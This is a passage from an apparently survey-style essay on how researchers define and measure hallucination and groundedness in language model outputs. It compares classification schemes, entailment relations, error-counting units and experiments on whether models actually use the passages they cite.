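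The rule has a cost. In the summary about Zac Goldsmith, it would make the correct election date "false". It would also erase the distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it, since both would receive the same value. It might be simpler to keep all three values and have evaluators declare whether unknown claims count. (The next section examines these logical relations more closely.)

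This choice can greatly change the result. If Cao and colleagues had counted only the 55 details that misrepresented the article, their rate would have fallen from 32% to about 2%, although some of the other false details may also have contradicted the article. The effect may be smaller for newer models. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by their better-performing models, and attributed 83% to misreading the article and 17% to adding outside facts. But the two studies used different news articles, and the older systems were trained on BBC summaries that contained added facts, which would have encouraged them to add their own.

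Some other definitions fit less easily:

- Ji and colleagues count "nonsensical" text as hallucination. Text too garbled to contain a checkable claim contains no false claim, so Liu and colleagues' definition would let it pass.
- Zhang and colleagues count an agent's violation of its instructions as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues call it an instruction-following error if the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct.
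- In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, someone asks an agent a question that its task materials do not answer, and it replies "1-2 weeks". They call this a hallucination because the estimate has no basis. Under Liu and colleagues' definition it would be unknown, unless the evaluator adds a closed-world rule.

The training-data definition fits more easily, since an evaluator can use the training data as *W*. The framework works better as a template for writing definitions than as a single definition that contains the others. Liu and colleagues partly agree, since they say they do not mean to proclaim "one true definition".

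### Replies to other views

Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a problem of calibration, in which a model answers when it should express uncertainty. Liu and colleagues agree that expressing uncertainty helps, but they imagine an agent whose representation of a web page is missing the Submit button. If the agent is well calibrated, it reports uncertainty about how to continue. This avoids a hallucination, but the agent still fails the task because its representation is incomplete. The example is a good argument that calibration cannot fix every failure, but a weaker reply to the view that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, because they concede that calibration prevented the hallucination.

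Liu and colleagues disagree with the view that better retrieval will solve the problem. They argue that retrieval works by enlarging *V*, which helps most when *W* consists of separate facts that documents contain. A model can still misread a document or mishandle a conflict between two. Retrieval also does little for questions that require inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

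A more practical objection is that summarisation, question answering and agents need different engineering, and engineers have made progress on each without a shared definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a common framework can predict which remedies will transfer between tasks. They expect retrieval to greatly improve factual answers, where *W* is a body of documents, but barely help with running code, where *W* is the state of a program. They also say the framework explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries while becoming less accurate about the world. These explanations are plausible, but the paper includes no tests of them. Its companion benchmark, HalluWorld, uses artificial worlds in which the evaluator knows every fact.

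Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, outside such worlds, no complete *W* exists for general questions. They suggest a limited and dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the evaluator then judges consistency with the snapshot instead of absolute truth. They also accept that a conflict policy may be subjective when sources disagree, but ask evaluators to state it anyway.

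They also recommend telling the model being tested what the policy is, which they believe nobody had explicitly proposed as a precondition for studying hallucination. Cheng and colleagues already do this in practice by instructing the model to use only the supplied document. Without such an instruction, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether a model misread the document or made a different but reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

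## What relation the output must bear to its source

Two evaluators can check the same output against the same source and disagree because they count different things as errors. One might count only contradictions, while another also counts unsupported additions or omitted facts.

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, compares three published ways of classifying such errors. His examples come from a simple kind of data-to-text generation, where the input is a short list of facts and the output should express all of them.

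### Four sentences about a restaurant

The input contains three facts about a restaurant, *x*: Type(*x*) = Restaurant, Food(*x*) = Italian and Price(*x*) = Low. A correct output would be "x is an affordable Italian restaurant". Van Deemter takes four outputs that differ from this one and labels them under each scheme.

Three schemes classify errors differently. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, count a hallucination when the output does not follow from the input, and an omission when the input does not follow from the output. The now usual division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, as Ji and colleagues define it, has no label for omissions. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people mark mistakes in computer-written basketball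 reports and sort them into incorrect numbers, incorrect names, incorrect words, context errors, uncheckable statements and other mistakes.

| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No label | No label |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Incorrect word |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Incorrect word |
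| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | No label |

Each scheme groups together errors that another scheme separates. For an input that describes an affordable Italian restaurant, Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same labels to "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although only the second contradicts the input (assuming that a restaurant serves one cuisine). Ji and colleagues' scheme separates those two, but it groups "a veggie restaurant" with "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant". Both add "veggie", but only the first omits the cuisine and the price.

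Thomson and Reiter's scheme merges the same two "veggie" sentences, and it has no label for the omission. Its other labels are less certain, and van Deemter accepts in a footnote that an annotator could call "affordable veggie Italian" uncheckable and "Norwegian" an incorrect name. A larger problem with this column is that Thomson and Reiter ask annotators to mark statements that are untrue in the world, not statements missing from the data. If the restaurant is vegetarian, their annotators should find no error in "veggie".

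Dušek and Kasner's software labels each statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral, which could have let them separate contradictions from additions, but they count both "contradicted" and "neutral" as failures. Keeping all three labels would help only if the software applied them correctly. In their own example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is by the river. The software rates a sentence about bringing your kids there as probably contradicted by these facts, although many pubs admit children.

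### Entailment in both directions

Van Deemter combines the first two schemes by asking whether the input entails the output and whether the output entails the input, which gives four possible combinations of answers. *A* entails *B* when *B* must be true if *A* is. When neither entails the other, he also asks whether the input entails the negation of the output, which separates outputs that contradict the input from outputs that are independent of it.

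He then applies the same analysis to a weather report whose input gives the temperature as above 22 degrees Celsius.

| Relation | Input ⊨ output? | Output ⊨ input? | Restaurant | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | "affordable Italian" | "above 22" |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "Italian" | "above 21" |
| Too strong | No | Yes | "affordable veggie Italian" | "above 23" |
| Independent | No | No | "veggie" | "below 25" |
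| Contradictory | No | No | "affordable Norwegian" | "below 22" |

If the input is "above 22 degrees", then "above 21" follows from it but is too weak, because it allows 21.5, which the input rules out. "Below 25" is independent of the input, because the input allows both 24, where "below 25" is true, and 27, where it is false.

The question about contradiction matters only in the last two rows. If an input entailed both an output and its negation, the input would be inconsistent. If an output entailed an input that contradicted it, the output would be inconsistent. Van Deemter first assumes that neither is inconsistent, then adds subcases for outputs that are true or false whatever the input:

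- A **tautology**, such as "x is Italian or not", is true in every situation. It follows from any input, so it is a special case of "too weak".
- A **self-contradiction**, such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant", cannot be true. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including the input, so it is a special case of "too strong".

An evaluator would probably want to report self-contradictions separately, because "too strong" is an odd description of a sentence that cannot be true. They do occur in practice. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five doctors to correct notes, most of them written by models, on 57 mock consultations. The doctors' comments on the generated notes mentioned 25 contradictions. One note reported both "no family history of bowel issues"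 and that the patient's father had had colon cancer, so a reader can tell that something in it is wrong without hearing the consultation.

Van Deemter also assumes that Thomson and Reiter would label all four faulty temperature sentences as incorrect numbers. That conflicts with their rule of checking against the world. If the actual temperature was 24 degrees, "above 21", "above 23" and "below 25" were true, so only "below 22" was an error.

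As with Cao and colleagues' news summaries, the error rate depends heavily on which relations count as errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had crowdworkers check 496 short "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The workers found incorrect content, which mostly means contradictions, in 7% of the highlights, uncheckable content in 20%, misleading content in 19%, and no errors in 58%. An evaluator who counted only incorrect content would report an error rate of 7%, and one who counted everything would report 42%. Both figures are probably too high, because experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half of them.

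### When leaving something out is an error

Dušek and Kasner test entailment in both directions because their systems have to express every fact in the input. Van Deemter thinks translation works much the same way, since a translation should say neither more nor less than the original. A summary, however, has to leave things out, so the document should entail the summary but not necessarily the reverse.

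For systems that choose which facts to mention, Dušek and Kasner suggest checking only for hallucinations. If the system also outputs its selection of facts, an evaluator can still check the text against that selection for both hallucinations and omissions. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, note that a 300-word report cannot convey 1,000 data points and treat the choice of facts as separate from accuracy.

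But if an evaluator drops the second direction without replacing it, a summary with almost no information can score perfectly. "x is a restaurant" follows from the input, and so does any tautology. Van Deemter therefore wants to limit the second requirement for summaries to the most important information.

Judging what is important is harder than spotting a mistake. Moramarco and colleagues had doctors count as an omission any medical fact that a note should have recorded but didn't. The generated notes averaged 6.6 omissions and 3.9 incorrect statements, compared with 3.9 and 1.3 for notes written by the consulting doctors. The evaluating doctors agreed less about omissions than about incorrect statements (0.37 against 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some doctors record almost everything, while others write down only the most important facts, so they differed on what a complete note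 contains.

Researchers also disagree about whether an omission is a kind of hallucination. *VIGIL* (2026), a benchmark for images that a model places in a new context, counts it as a hallucination when a picture lacks an object the instructions required. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) counts the two separately. Six experts examined 100 outputs from a text generator that language-model agents had programmed, and found no hallucinations but omissions in 6% of the outputs. Under a definition like *VIGIL*'s, the hallucination rate would be 6% instead of zero.

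Some errors are hard to classify because the output partly includes and partly omits a detail from the input, as when it misspells a name. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* counts a misspelled name as a minor hallucination. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) calls it a distortion and applies the same label to a wrong unit of measurement.

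Open-ended question answering has no input in van Deemter's sense. An answer should not simply restate the question, so it makes no sense to require either to entail the other. Van Deemter considers treating all the data that shaped the answer as its input. But a large body of text is likely to contradict itself, so in classical logic every answer would follow from it. Avoiding this would require a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, and would make it much harder to say what "follows from" means.

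The alternative is to ask whether the output is true, rather than whether the input entails it, and whether the output is informative enough for its purpose, rather than whether it entails the input. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always answer the new questions objectively, for instance about a political essay. An evaluator can still look for tautologies and self-contradictions, since that requires only the output.

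### Vague words, metaphors and likely inferences

Even when a task has a clear input, people may disagree about what follows from it, such as whether a temperature above 22 degrees entails "It's a warm day". In restaurant data, Dušek and Kasner's software rejected "cheap" as a description of prices under £20, and "adult-only" as a description of a restaurant that is not family-friendly. Rejecting "adult-only" is defensible, because a restaurant can be a poor choice for families without banning children, but people who work with this dataset generally accept the phrase. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 cases where their software and an older hand-written script gave different results, and 40 of them involved interpreting values like these.

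The meaning of specialist words can be just as uncertain. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), Reiter argues against treating hallucination as a simple yes-or-no property. One of his examples is the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Some basketball fans use "frontcourt" to mean the center and both forwards, while others mean only the center and the power forward, so annotators disagreed about whether the sentence was true. Thomson and colleagues tried giving them a glossary, but annotators who thought they already knew the word did not always look it up.

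Metaphor causes a different kind of mistake. A weather report might contain the phrase "wall-to-wall sunshine", which a literal check would wrongly find unsupported by the data. Van Deemter recommends working out what a sentence means in context before testing entailment. This would solve the problem for familiar metaphors, but much of the judgement would then fall to the interpretation step, which the logic does not cover.

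Likely inferences are harder to settle, because readers may understand the sentence and still disagree about whether to allow it. Suppose the data list a Memphis Grizzlies home game but not its city. A report that the game took place in Memphis is very probably right, but teams occasionally play "home" games elsewhere. The data do not entail the location, so a strict evaluator would always mark an error. Thomson and colleagues would mark one only if the game took place somewhere else. They argue that inferences like this are much of what makes a written report more useful than a table.

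The doctors in Moramarco and colleagues' study also disagreed over whether a text may include inferences from its source. They marked several medical conditions in a human doctor's note as incorrect because the patient had not mentioned them. The clinician who supervised the study rechecked the note and found nothing wrong, since the consulting doctor had inferred those conditions from the conversation. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that marks hallucinated passages, acknowledges that some of its labels are questionable because the marked text is an acceptable paraphrase or a "modest inference".

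Thomson and colleagues' rule works for basketball because anyone can look up where a game took place, but it gives little guidance on praise. Van Deemter describes a pilot study of advertisements in which annotators ignore claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a dissatisfied customer would struggle to disprove them in court. Schmidtová and colleagues similarly accept "a local gem" in a hotel highlight. Both exceptions seem sensible for advertising, but the same praise might well be an error in a hotel inspector's report.

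The logical categories also do not measure how much an output gets wrong. "x is a Norwegian restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" both contradict the input, so they belong to the same category, although only the first also omits the price. Likewise, "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a veggie restaurant" both count as independent of the restaurant data.

### True statements that mislead

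A sentence can be literally true and still mislead readers. Reiter quotes a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Most readers would assume that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he scored his 15 points for the opposing team, the Phoenix Suns. Thomson and Reiter call this a context error, and 19 of the 418 errors they found in 21 computer-written reports were of this kind.

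Misleading statements appear in other fields too. Moramarco and colleagues describe a consultation note that recorded a patient as "not working" when they had been off sick for a few days, which made them sound unemployed. In hotel descriptions, Schmidtová and colleagues warn about words with two meanings, such as "pool", which can mean a swimming pool or a table game. They also ask whether an attraction 10 km away is "close", since a guest with a car might think so but one without might feel deceived.

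Reiter argues that any statement that leads the reader to a false belief is a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This matches what readers care about, but whether a statement counts as a hallucination then depends on who is reading. The sentence about Thomas would not mislead a fan who knew that he played for the Suns. An evaluator who adopts Reiter's rule therefore has to decide what a typical reader knows.

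Van Deemter suggests borrowing a logic of beliefs and intentions that other researchers developed to analyse lying. In this logic, a speaker tells a *half-truth* when four conditions hold:

- The speaker communicates a statement, *p*.
- *p* is true.
- The hearer believes that if *p* is true, then so is another statement, *r*.
- *r* is false, and the speaker never states it.

For example, someone boasts of a permanent job without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. The hearer concludes that the job is secure.

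Omissions can mislead in a similar way. If a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, people will assume that none is coming. An evaluator who checked only for unsupported statements would find nothing wrong with the forecast, although the omission could be far more dangerous than an incorrect temperature. The logic explicitly includes the hearer's beliefs in the definition, but someone still has to find out what those beliefs are. Van Deemter expects annotators to disagree considerably when they apply such categories to essays.

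### How much harm an error does

The logical relation between an output and its source does not show how much an error matters. Reiter compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly saying that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while wrongly saying this about the patient's wife probably would not affect the patient's care. Both statements could have the same logical relation to the consultation, and most hallucination counts would treat them equally.

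Moramarco and colleagues had doctors mark an error as critical if it could create legal liability. In one note, a human doctor wrote that the patient's wife and children were all vomiting, when the patient had said that only one child had been sick. The supervising clinician considered this error non-critical.

Schmidtová and colleagues estimated how errors would affect a hotel's business. Of 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors, the researchers judged that 32 were not errors. Another 13 would be unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause complaints but no demand for compensation, and only 2 could lead to a compensation claim or serious damage to the hotel's reputation. Incorrect statements were the most likely to have a larger impact, followed by uncheckable ones.

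Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations may be preferable if fewer of them are harmful. This is a strong reason to report how severe hallucinations are as well as how many there are. It is less clear how to combine the two into one score, because a doctor and a hotel manager would weight the same kind of error very differently.

### Counting claims or counting answers

Even if evaluators agree on every error, they can report different error rates depending on what they count. Suppose a model gives ten answers of ten claims each, and five of them each contain one false claim. The error rate is 5% if evaluators count claims (five of 100) and 50% if they count answers (five of ten). If all five false claims were in the same answer, the rate by claim would still be 5%, but the rate by answer would be 10%.

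Longer answers also tend to do worse when evaluators count by answer. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of ten-claim answers and 64% of twenty-claim answers will contain at least one error, even though the model is equally reliable per claim. Real errors often cluster, because one mistake leads to another, and this clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error.

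OpenAI published both kinds of rate with its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers four models:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The o3 model does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but slightly worse per response. The unit of counting may not fully explain this reversal, because the second column includes only major errors. It also made more correct claims per response than GPT-4o (7.7 against 6.8), which suggests that its responses were longer and gave it more chances to make mistakes.

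The unit also affects how large an improvement appears. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. A gap like this is unsurprising if many responses contain several errors, since a response counts as wrong whether it has three false claims or one.

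Counting how many texts contain errors can hide every difference between systems when the texts are long and have many errors. In *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Reiter and Thomson note that none of the basketball reports they had examined was free of errors. The best report contained seven, so every system had an error rate of 100% by report. When Thomson and Reiter counted individual errors, they found an average of 15.0 per report for one system, and 20.3 and 20.9 for the other two. However, each system had described different games, so the comparison was not controlled.

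The number of errors in a sentence can also be unclear. One example is "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", written about a game in which Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound and Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. An annotator can mark two incorrect numbers or one incorrect name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the correction with the fewest errors, which here means changing the name.

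That rule is hard to apply to a badly garbled sentence. Thomson and colleagues describe one about a player called "Dwyane Dragic", whose name and statistics matched nobody in the game. One annotator assumed the sentence was about Goran Dragić and marked seven errors. Another assumed it was about Lou Williams and marked nine, although this reading required changing fewer characters. The first annotator was right by Thomson and colleagues' rule. But the instructions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), an image-description benchmark, tell annotators to mark as few characters as possible, which would favour the second.

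## Whether groundedness means support or use

Even when a cited passage supports a model's statement, a reader may not know whether the model used the passage or had already learned the fact in training. Some researchers call an answer grounded if the retrieved documents support it, while others also require that the model relied on them. A few compute a score from the model's internal workings and call that groundedness.

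### The "according to" test

The standard test of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), who called their framework Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement passes if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "According to this source" in front. If the source reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", a reader would accept "According to this source, Germany's capital is Berlin" but reject "According to this source, Berlin is Germany's largest city", even though Berlin is the largest.

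In AIS, human annotators decide whether a source fully supports a statement. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes two successors. AutoAIS replaces the annotators with entailment software, and AttrScore adds finer labels such as "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". None of these tests requires information about how the model produced the statement.

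*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) also defines groundedness as support, meaning that a reader can trace each claim to a source. But it describes a "correct but unsupported" failure, in which a model answers from its training instead of from the documents. In the paper's example, the retrieved document is about Shakespeare's life and mentions only *Hamlet*, and the model answers that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. This answer lacks support and presumably came from memory, so the two descriptions seem interchangeable here. To detect the failure, the paper suggests asking the question with and without the documents, because identical answers may mean that the model ignored them. This tests whether the model used the documents, so an answer could fail even if the documents fully support it.

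### A supported answer that did not use its source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an answer from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that document, so the answer passes the AIS test. But suppose the model produced "Berlin" from memory and then attached a document that agreed. The answer and citation would look the same, even though the document played no part in producing the answer.

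Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They distinguish *citation correctness*, which requires only that the document supports the statement, from *citation faithfulness*, which has three conditions:

- The document is one of those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Citation faithfulness is a form of explanation faithfulness because it treats a citation as an account of where the answer came from. But Wallat and colleagues point out that what they call correctness is what other authors call "answer faithfulness." Two papers could therefore give the Berlin answer opposite labels while agreeing on what happened.

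A model can also use a document that doesn't support its answer. Suppose a document reports that Germany moved its government from Bonn to Berlin, and the model misreads it and answers "Bonn". The model relied on the document, so the answer would count as grounded under a definition based on use alone. Wallat and colleagues avoid this by requiring both support and use.

A reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital has little reason to care how the model found the answer. Wallat and colleagues argue that use matters more in law and medicine, where the documents are hard to check and a wrong answer can do serious harm. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go further in *Cited but Unused*, claiming that a passage cannot help to confirm a statement it did not produce. This seems too strong, because a reliable document is evidence for what it states, however the model found its answer.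 But if the model did not use the document, the reader has no assurance that a different document would have changed the answer.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each.

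After the model had answered, the researchers took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again. The added phrase gives no real information, so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words instead of citing what it had used.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the researchers had chosen it at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

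The abstract's phrase "up to 57% of the citations" is easy to misread. The 57% is a share of trials in which researchers had planted a phrase in a relevant document, so it does not estimate how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The denominator also seems to leave out some trials. The 12% for random documents is out of 936 question-answer pairs, which is 70% of the 1,344 tested. This matches the top of the 63% to 70% range that Wallat and colleagues give for how often the model repeated the original phrase, so they probably counted only the trials where it did. The same presumably applies to the 57%.

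Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

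For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of trials on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None did detectably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages.

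They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites the passage when nothing has been planted in it. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of trials, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. After planting, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like severe post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe looking for citations of the particular phrase, so their 55% may not have this problem.

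Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage could be following instructions. The prompt restricted its answers to the passages, and after planting, the passage does contain some of the claim's words. They did not check by hand how often this alternative explanation fits.

### Changing the fact in the documents

Abbas and colleagues find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it gives the false number, and that it answered from memory if it repeats the original. They discard most other cases.

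For example, after they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages, one model answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". The answer is false, but it shows that the model followed the passages. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model answered 1037 but still cited two of the passages.

By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims from each of six models came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, although it is smaller than the largest Qwen model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, so a reader could not identify them by looking for missing citations.

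These later results make post-rationalization look less common than the 57% suggests, but they do not show that the figure was wrong for Command R+, which neither study tested. They also show how much the rate depends on the experiment:

- **Distance of the change.** When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.6%. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it was 16.3%. A model that rejects an absurd date may simply be showing good judgement.
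- **Leftover clues.** At first they changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading. Correcting this and excluding questions that contained the value reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.
- **Objections.** In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also gave the original and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these as use of the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

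Changing a fact also creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. This shows that the model usually follows the passages when they contradict its memory, but not which of the two produced the original answer when they agreed. Both may have contributed, and either might have been enough alone. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence more than the origin of claims in general.

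van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that researchers need to look inside the model, because outputs alone cannot establish use. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a simple question, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence.

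Citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing, the model added over 90% of its missing citations, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. This suggests that citing can be partly independent of how the model finds the answer. But the detailed analysis covers only one model and very simple questions, and it explains the citations better than it explains the source of the answers.

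### Scoring groundedness from attention

Repeating every question with altered documents takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for scores that they can compute from a single answer. They often evaluate such a score by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases correctly identified against the share of negative cases wrongly included, as the score's threshold changes. If supported statements are the positive cases, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half.

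Suppose three supported statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one supported and one unsupported statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, compute a groundedness score for summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports. They use *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes when the model produces the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). For each token *t* in the summary, they average the weights across the whole network to get *ā*ₜ(*i*), the attention to source token *i*. They add up these weights within each source sentence *S* and take the largest total:

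*c*ₜ = max over *S* of Σ *ā*ₜ(*i*), for *i* in *S*

The groundedness of a summary sentence is an aggregate of *c*ₜ over its tokens, such as the mean or the maximum. A high value means that the model's attention was concentrated on one source sentence. An accurate sentence that combines details from five source sentences could have a low score, so the measure is not equivalent to support. A high score also does not establish that the model used the source sentence, since Yan and colleagues describe their attention measure as "correlational, not causal".

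They tested the score against support, as labeled by another language model, Claude Opus 4.6. With the aggregate that worked best for each model, the AUROC was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, but only 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. With the mean, which was best for the medical model, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.52. A simpler score based on the similarity between the summary and the source did about as well on the medical model (0.76) and better on Qwen3-8B (0.70), without using the attention weights.

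Abbas and colleagues tried the reverse, using a measure of support to detect use. Entailment software had an average AUROC of 0.51 at telling claims made from memory apart from claims that followed the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support finds nothing wrong. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but this experiment tested the claims against altered passages, which no longer contained the numbers the model had remembered. The software should have scored the claims from memory as unsupported, but for Qwen2.5-7B it gave them higher entailment scores on average than the claims that followed the passages (0.33 against 0.21). The result is therefore at least as much evidence that the software fails to detect wrong dates as it is evidence for their explanation.

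The best detector measures how much the passages change the model's predictions at the disputed number. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. Claims from memory are rare, so even a fairly good ranking produces many false alarms, which AUROC does not reflect.

### Eight scorers and three tasks

Researchers who agree that groundedness means support still have to choose how to score it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight metrics that people often treat as interchangeable. One counts shared words, two compare the meanings of whole sentences, and one combines word overlap with sentence similarity. BERTScore compares texts token by token, using a language model's representations of the tokens. Two more are entailment models trained on different data, and the last, MiniCheck, is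 a model designed to check claims against documents.

Ding and colleagues also separate three tasks that researchers tend to combine under "attribution":

- **Provenance or topicality:** ranking passages so that a relevant one comes first.
- **Generated-answer attribution:** predicting whether people judge that the cited evidence supports a sentence in a model's answer.
- **Fact-check entailment:** predicting whether people judge that evidence supports a short, edited claim.

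None of these tasks tests whether a model used a passage, in Wallat and colleagues' sense of "use". Even "provenance" means only that a passage is relevant or belongs to the same example as the sentence, not that it influenced a model.

Different scorers did well on different tasks. The two entailment models and MiniCheck had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on fact-checking, while the other five scored about 0.6. But on one of the passage-ranking datasets, an entailment model put a suitable passage first only 59% of the time, compared with 78% for word overlap and 93% for sentence similarity. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because sentences in that dataset combine information from several passages.

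The scorers' performance also varied within generated-answer attribution. This table gives the AUROC of five scorers on the four datasets in the main comparison and on HAGRID, a separate set that the researchers used as a check:

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment (MNLI) | Entailment (FEVER) | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
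| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model trained on the MNLI dataset was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but was close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore was the best on LFQA and second to last on AttributedQA.

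Ding and colleagues compare the two datasets' full rankings of the scorers using Kendall's tau. This is the number of scorer pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. The result here was −0.64, because 23 of the 28 pairs appear in opposite orders.

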